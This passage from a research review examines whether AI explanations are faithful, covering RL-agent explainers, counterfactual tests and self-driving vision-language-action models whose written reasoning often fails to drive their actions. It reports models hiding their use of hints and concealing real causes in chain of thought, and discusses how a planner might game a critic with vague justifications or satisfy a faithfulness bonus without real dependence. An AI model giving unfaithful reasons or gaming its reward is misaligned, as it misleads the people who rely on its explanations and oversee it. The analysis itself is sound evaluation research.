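The appendix is probably right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind of explanation, so the comparison with no explanation should have the smallest standard error, and the factor of 14 has the smallest one. Also, if the main text were right, reading the tree's conditions would have made people much worse at predicting than reading nothing.

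These factors multiply the odds of being right, not the percentage. If people were right half the time without an explanation, a factor of 14 would raise that to about 93%, and a factor of 4 would raise it to 80%.

The accuracy of people's predictions did not differ significantly between the tree method's explanations and the human expert's ($p = 0.455$). This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test depended on only 16 cases, split 10 to 6, in which one kind of explanation led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. Participants also clearly preferred the human expert's explanations.

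Participants did not significantly prefer the tree method's explanations to those generated from raw states and actions, even though the raw-data explanations were far worse for predicting the agent's behavior. Some said in interviews that an explanation could be valid for another agent even if it didn't fit this one's strategy. Participants also couldn't reliably spot hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. As in the Pac-Man studies, participants' ratings were a poor measure of what they had learned.

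### Checking facts against exact probabilities

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses probabilistic model checking to detect false statements that readers may miss. This technique calculates exactly how likely a system is to reach a given kind of state. It needs a complete transition model with a finite number of states. The user writes questions such as "what is the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal?" in temporal logic.

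The answer $V(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a goal. In any other state, it is the best average over the states that could come next:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

These are ordinary undiscounted action values for an agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. One way to solve the equations is to start with 1 for every goal and 0 everywhere else, then recalculate all the values until they stop changing. At the fork, this gives 1 for the long way and 0.8 for the short way. A second calculation gives the lowest possible probability of reaching a hazard, which is 0 at the fork because the long way avoids the trap.

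These probabilities also reveal dead ends and bottlenecks. A state is a dead end if the probability of reaching the goal from it is 0. To find out whether every successful route passes through a state, the program makes that state impossible to leave and recalculates. If the goal can no longer be reached from the start, the state is a bottleneck.

Gross and Spieker turned such facts into ten types of question. A language model might have to name the best or worst action, rank all the actions, estimate the chance of success, or decide which of two states is safer. It answers in a fixed format, so a program can compare the answer with the calculated one. The program also selects questions that should be hard, such as comparisons between two states with nearly equal chances of success.

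One study tested three language models in seven small environments, including a slippery grid, the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and a job-scheduling task. Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, passed 85% of the test cases, and the mid-size Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters, passed 43%, while random answers passed 51%.

The small model's below-chance score may be an accident. On randomly selected questions, it did about as well as random answers (55% against 54%). In four environments, every model and the random answerer scored exactly 0 or 1 on the two questions that compare how promising and how safe states are, which suggests that each of those scores came from a single case. Without those scores, the small model averages about 50% and random answers about 47%, and the order of the two larger models does not change.

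Scores also varied widely around the 85% average. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river crossing but only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so a language model may know the solution from its training data.

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested for this kind of reliance on memory. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain why agents had crashed in Lunar Lander, then repeated the test with the game's name removed and the agent's state presented in reverse. The explanations were about as good or slightly better the second time, so the models apparently didn't need to be told which game it was. But GPT-5 graded the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers reviewed the grades. The models were also explaining an outcome, the crash, so a correct answer could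 cite the lander's tilt and speed without explaining why the policy fired a particular engine.

Gross and Spieker's test has a similar limitation, because all its questions are about the environment and the best possible behaviour in it, and none are about what a particular policy does. They argue that a language model that gets facts about the environment wrong cannot faithfully explain any policy in it, so passing the test is a necessary condition. That seems right for explanations that cite the real consequences of an action, but passing is far from sufficient. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent at the fork takes the short way, and a language model that doesn't know this could still correctly answer that the long way is more likely to reach the goal.

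Gross and Spieker point out that the same technique can calculate how likely a particular policy is to reach the goal. This would expose a false claim about what the policy achieves, but it would not show whether the policy chose an action because of that result.

### Rerunning the policy on an edited state

A claim about a policy needs to be tested on that policy. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes FAX, a method that tests claims this way before the user sees the explanation. A language model first gathers evidence with existing tools, such as HIGHLIGHTS, and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one.

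Suppose the draft claims that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can remove iron from the state and run the real policy on the changed state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the action changes as the claim implies, the claim can stay. When a test fails or its result is unclear, the final answer must omit the claim or express uncertainty. FAX can also search for a change to the state that would alter the agent's decision, and confirm the effect by running the policy.

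Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, an open-world game in which agents collect resources and make tools. They trained three agents: one with extra rewards for progress towards diamonds, one with rewards for a large inventory and one with penalties for attacking monsters. The 41 test scenarios included questions about when an agent would sleep and why it made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to write five predictions, each consisting of a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. They then ran the agent on each edited state and counted the correct predictions. The language model also rated how informative each explanation was.

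| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, revised after reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Asking the language model to reflect on its draft barely changed the score, but testing the draft's claims more than doubled it. The language model with tools produced untested explanations that were as informative as FAX's and slightly more fluent (0.99 against 0.97), so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

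Kim and colleagues also show that a language model can seem to explain another model faithfully when it is drawing on general knowledge. On three standard datasets, where random explanations would score about 0.5, a language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset, such as glucose for predicting diabetes, and retrained the models. The score of the language model without tools fell, while FAX scored 0.71. The language model had apparently been describing what usually predicts diabetes, which happened to be what the original model used.

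The score of 0.46 is harder to interpret than the comparison, because it isn't the percentage of statements that were true and the tests differed between explanations. An explanation that made a few simple claims could therefore have had easier tests than one that described a whole strategy. Predictions might also have repeated edits that FAX had already tried. Kim and colleagues didn't include a comparison with a language model that could query the policy just as often without testing specific claims, so some of the improvement may simply come from having more information.

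They did not test whether the explanations help people, and the language models that wrote and scored the explanations all came from the Qwen family. The method works only if one is allowed to query the policy and can meaningfully edit the state. Such edits are possible in Crafter, where the state consists of 104 named features, but removing an object from a camera image would be much harder. FAX used about 39,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per question, compared with 15,000 without testing.

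A single edit can also give the wrong result. Beechey and colleagues' second car still turns right when the arrow is covered, because it can see the distance. FAX could therefore reject the claim that the arrow influenced the turn, although covering both signs would show that the arrow can influence it. Kim and colleagues caution that even when an edit changes the decision, the edited feature may not be the only cause.

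### Two agents with the same policy

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from observed behaviour, but mechanistic faithfulness requires experiments on the steps between input and action. Experiments that rerun a policy on edited states don't meet this requirement because they change only the input.

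At the fork, such experiments could show whether the agent avoids traps or red paint, if its state includes both as features. But they would not show the user what the agent expects to happen on a painted floor.

Two blackjack agents could play identically in every state, one because it overestimates the risk of going bust and the other because it receives an extra penalty for going bust. Recordings of their play and tests on edited states would give the same results for both, so no language model could use this evidence to tell the agents apart.

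A language model can infer more about an agent if engineers give it more than the policy's choices. Given the two agents' belief maps, for instance, it could tell the user in a sentence how the maps differ, and someone could check that sentence against the numbers in the maps.

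## Driving models that state their reasons in words

In some recent self-driving systems, the network that drives the car also writes the explanation, whereas a language model that explains another agent's policy can only observe that policy from outside. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short text about the scene and what the car should do, and then output a path. The text is a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. For example, the model might write that a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing and that the car will therefore slow down.

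This looks much more like an agent giving its own reasons. The text comes before the action, it comes from the system that chooses the action, and the system takes it into account when it computes the path. But the system also takes the images into account. If $o$ is what the car observes, $z$ the text and $a$ the path, the model works in two stages:

$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z,o)$$

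The second stage still depends on $o$, so the network can brake for the pedestrian without using the sentence about the pedestrian. That sentence would then be true but would have had no effect on the braking.

### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent model of this kind. The model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, navigation instructions. A vision-language model writes the reasoning, and a second network, the action expert, generates the path. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten small steps into 64 pairs of values, each giving the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns over a tenth of a second. At each step, it can use what the vision-language model computed from the images as well as the reasoning.

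The model first learned from recordings of people driving, with a written reason for each decision. Human annotators watched two seconds of video and marked anything that might influence the driver, such as a crossing pedestrian. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and explained it using only the causes they had already marked. This order kept them from citing something that happened later. They also had to prefer the immediate cause, so if a car was waiting behind another at a red light, they wrote that it stopped because of the car in front. NVIDIA wanted people to verify about a tenth of the data and used models such as GPT-5 to label the rest.

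In these labels, an observer explains why somebody else drove that way. The labels are probably often right about the driver, but they can't describe the network's reasons, because they existed before the network learned from them. The network learns which reasons people usually give for each manoeuvre, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment knew the usual reasons for choosing stockings.

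NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward good paths, good reasoning (as judged by a large language model) and agreement between the two. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this raised the reasoning quality score by 45% and the agreement score by 37%. Compared with a model that outputs only a path, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in simulation.

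### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the action, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. NVIDIA's driving results are evidence that the reasoning is functional, but functional reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. For instance, learning to write about pedestrians might teach the network to notice them, which would improve its driving even if it ignored the text when computing the path.

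Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator looked at the image and both models' texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each model's path was from the human driver's.

Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably when the text also improved, but it sometimes improved when the annotator preferred the old text. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and driving inconclusive, and a sample of 200 scenes split into six categories is too small to support a much stronger claim.

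The unchanged texts could also reflect faithful reasoning. "Keep lane because the road is clear" fits many paths, some smoother than others, so training could improve the path while the stated reason stayed just as accurate. The cases where the path improved but the text got worse are harder to explain this way.

### Overwriting the reason

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Foutter and colleagues base their definition of faithfulness on this idea. They divide the text into a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, and require each stage to depend only on the one before it:

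$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$$

The images now affect the path only through the text. If someone overwrites the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path has to turn right, even if the images had led the model to stay in its lane. If the car turns only because a fallen tree blocks the lane, it must go straight once the tree is gone.

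Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a real car. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, so a network that received only those words couldn't steer safely. A more workable standard would be for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to determine the details. It also seems unreasonable to require a car to turn into a wall because the text says "turn". If the car doesn't turn, the images can overrule the text, but the text might still determine what the car does in ordinary cases. Engineers would learn more by overwriting the decision with another manoeuvre that is possible in the same scene.

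### Why agreement is not enough

Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training objective, so they instead check whether the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification.

A model can pass all five checks without using its text to decide how to drive. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian, computes a braking path directly from the images, and separately writes that it will brake for the pedestrian. The text and the path agree because both come from the same images, so the car would still brake if someone changed the text to "accelerate".

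Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge, agreement is necessary for faithfulness as they define it. But the proof also assumes that each stage follows from the previous one in meaning as well as in cause. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that it sees a pedestrian, and brakes for that reason. It has stated its real reason, but it would fail the first check because there is no pedestrian in the image. The checks therefore measure a mixture of the text's faithfulness and its correctness.

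### Training against a critic

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio so that they could use agreement as a reward. They collected 40,000 examples, each with a scene, a text and a path, and introduced contradictions into half of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each of the five links as consistent or inconsistent, and the critic, a smaller model, learned to predict those labels. Four people also labelled 100 examples, and Gemini matched their majority label 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The critic predicted Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

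The planner's reward combined the accuracy of its path, a term for correct formatting and the critic's verdicts:

$$r_{\text{faith}} = \sum_{\text{links}} \log P(\text{consistent})$$

Because of the logarithm, a single bad link lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5, but it falls to about −5 if one link's probability drops to 0.01.

The researchers trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, alongside planners trained with other rewards:

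| Reward | Average path error | All checks passed | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Match with a reference answer | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. The path error was about 4% higher than with a reward for accuracy alone. On American scenes, the lead over the planner trained to match a reference answer was only 2.4 points.

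Gemini scored all of these results and also produced the labels used to train the critic, and the planner was trained to score well with that critic. The test scenes were new, so the planner can't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned what kinds of justification Gemini accepts. Gemini was told to count a justification as fitting the path if it is too vague to make a specific claim about the car's motion. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, and the result would look the same as an improvement in faithfulness. Judgements by people who had no part in the critic's training would be better evidence.

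Another planner was trained with a reward closer to the causal definition. The reward was higher if the planner's path was more probable given its own reasoning than given reasoning for a different manoeuvre. This planner passed all the checks only 43.9% of the time, hardly more than the planner rewarded for accuracy alone. The reward may not have worked, or it may have made the path depend more on the text without making the two agree. Overwriting the text after training would have helped distinguish these explanations.

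### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested the planners on rare events. They used Gemini to edit a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change, without being told which hazard to look for. A response counted as a full success only if the text and the path both changed sensibly in response to the hazard and agreed with each other.

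The planner trained with the critic achieved this in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model. The reported 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness amounts to about five scenes versus three. Foutter and colleagues call the results a directional signal, partly because none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

The difference in driving was larger. The critic-trained planner's path reacted appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. But the critic-trained planner's text correctly identified the hazard and stated an appropriate reaction in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car's path responded well to the hazard but its text did not explain it properly. Someone who relied on the text in those scenes would have missed or misunderstood the reason for the manoeuvre.

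### What happens when the text changes

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of intervention the causal definition calls for. They tested Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. After a model had written its reasoning, they changed the text, had the model generate a path from it, and measured how far the new path was from the original.

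Any change of wording might affect the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. They therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. To give the results a scale, they also measured how much the path changed when they blanked out the camera images. The table expresses the effect of each edit as a percentage of that change:

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
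|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was removed than when its content changed. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rephrasing its original decision. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of content. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

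That may be too pessimistic about Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras hides the road, so changing a sentence about one decision could hardly have as large an effect. Even in a perfectly faithful model, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or so. But these distances don't show whether the car did what the new text said, since a change in the wrong direction counts just as much. A count of how often the car carried out the substituted decision would be easier to interpret.

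Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference is that Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, while the released version of R1 was not. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model depend more on what its text says, although one pair of models is limited evidence.

### Matching the path without causing it

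Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited texts described the paths correctly. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 such scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both no better than a coin toss.

AutoVLA therefore usually describes its direction correctly, but changing the stated decision has little effect on its path, which agreement checks can't detect. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could make the text and the path agree without either influencing the other.

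The Alpamayo models' poor scores may be due more to the test than to the models. The test measured only which side the path ended on. If a car moves slightly to the right to pass a lorry on a road that curves left, its path still ends on the left. Foutter and colleagues included a warning about this problem when they prompted Gemini to label manoeuvres. Many of Alpamayo's stated decisions may be small movements like this. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart in one set of scenes, which suggests larger manoeuvres.

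In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model had named as relevant, then ran the model again. The new texts never described the removed object as present, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described moving right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers removed the truck, the text described moving left because of another vehicle, yet the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

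Their results fit with an earlier study by Song and colleagues, which Manalu and colleagues describe. Song's team trained driving models with and without various kinds of information, found that the models could still plan well without generating any reasoning, and called the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". However, a model that drives well without reasoning may still use its reasoning when it has some. Only an experiment on the same trained model can show whether it does.

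### Reasons for speaking or staying silent

Agents sometimes also need to explain why they did nothing. Mendi and Bent (*Why2Speak*, 2026) studied a language model that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations were synthetic, and each opportunity to speak had a labelled reason, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. The model, Qwen3-8B, can decide with or without writing out its reasoning first.

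Before any further training, the model's stated reason matched the labelled one in 37.8% of cases. This rose to 42.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and to 47.4% with an added bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. A match shows only that the model named a good reason to speak, because the label describes what the conversation needed, which is a justifying reason. The model might have spoken for some other reason.

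Mendi and Bent regard the absolute figures as unreliable and small differences between them as noise. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into five categories, and when two people independently sorted a sample of 120, they chose the same category only 38% of the time.

They also used probes to look for the reason inside the network. A probe applied after the model has finished its reasoning may only be recovering the reason from the text the model has just written. If a probe found the same reason before the reasoning started, when there was no such text, that would be much better evidence that the model already had the reason it went on to give.

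When the stated and labelled reasons differed, the probe results depended on timing. In the model without further training, the late probe matched the stated reason in 40% of these cases and the labelled one in 20%. The early probe matched the stated reason in 26% and the labelled one in 35%, though the gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance. The late result alone would have suggested that the model was reporting a reason it already had.

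The model may have worked out its reason while writing, so the early probe's failure doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. Probes for the decision itself support this. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Before the reasoning, they scored 0.66, hardly better than a simple classifier that saw only the conversation (0.63). The score stayed at about that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the score was already almost 1 at the start. The reasoning model therefore doesn't seem to have decided in advance and then rationalised the decision.

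Mendi and Bent tested whether the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, which changed 40% of decisions. When they kept the first half of the real reasoning, only 28% changed. The difference of about 13 percentage points indicates that the content had a modest influence. Much of the remaining change came from disrupting the model's usual format, since the model tends to speak at almost every opportunity when it doesn't reason first.

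The bonus for depending on the reasoning did not increase this influence. The model received the bonus if cutting the reasoning short changed its decision, which could happen if the model only needed some text in the usual place, whatever the text said. A model trained on any measure of faithfulness, including the driving critic, may likewise learn to satisfy the measure in an unintended way.

The model that wrote out its reasons also did worse at deciding when to speak. It missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 8% for the version trained to decide directly, and both interrupted unnecessarily about a quarter of the time. NVIDIA found that reasoning improved performance in driving, so whether explanations reduce performance seems to depend on the task and the training.

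### General-purpose models

Researchers have found similar gaps in language models that answer questions. Mendi and Bent cite studies in which models followed a misleading cue without mentioning it, gave the same answer after researchers corrupted their reasoning, or had encoded the answer before they began to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answer and found that models that used a hint usually did not mention it in their reasoning.

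Manalu and colleagues point out that an explanation can leave out an influence and still be faithful. No short text can list everything that affected a decision. A car's explanation that it is braking for a pedestrian needn't mention that the road is dry, even if the car would have braked earlier on a wet one. The omission matters more if the car would have braked even without the pedestrian.
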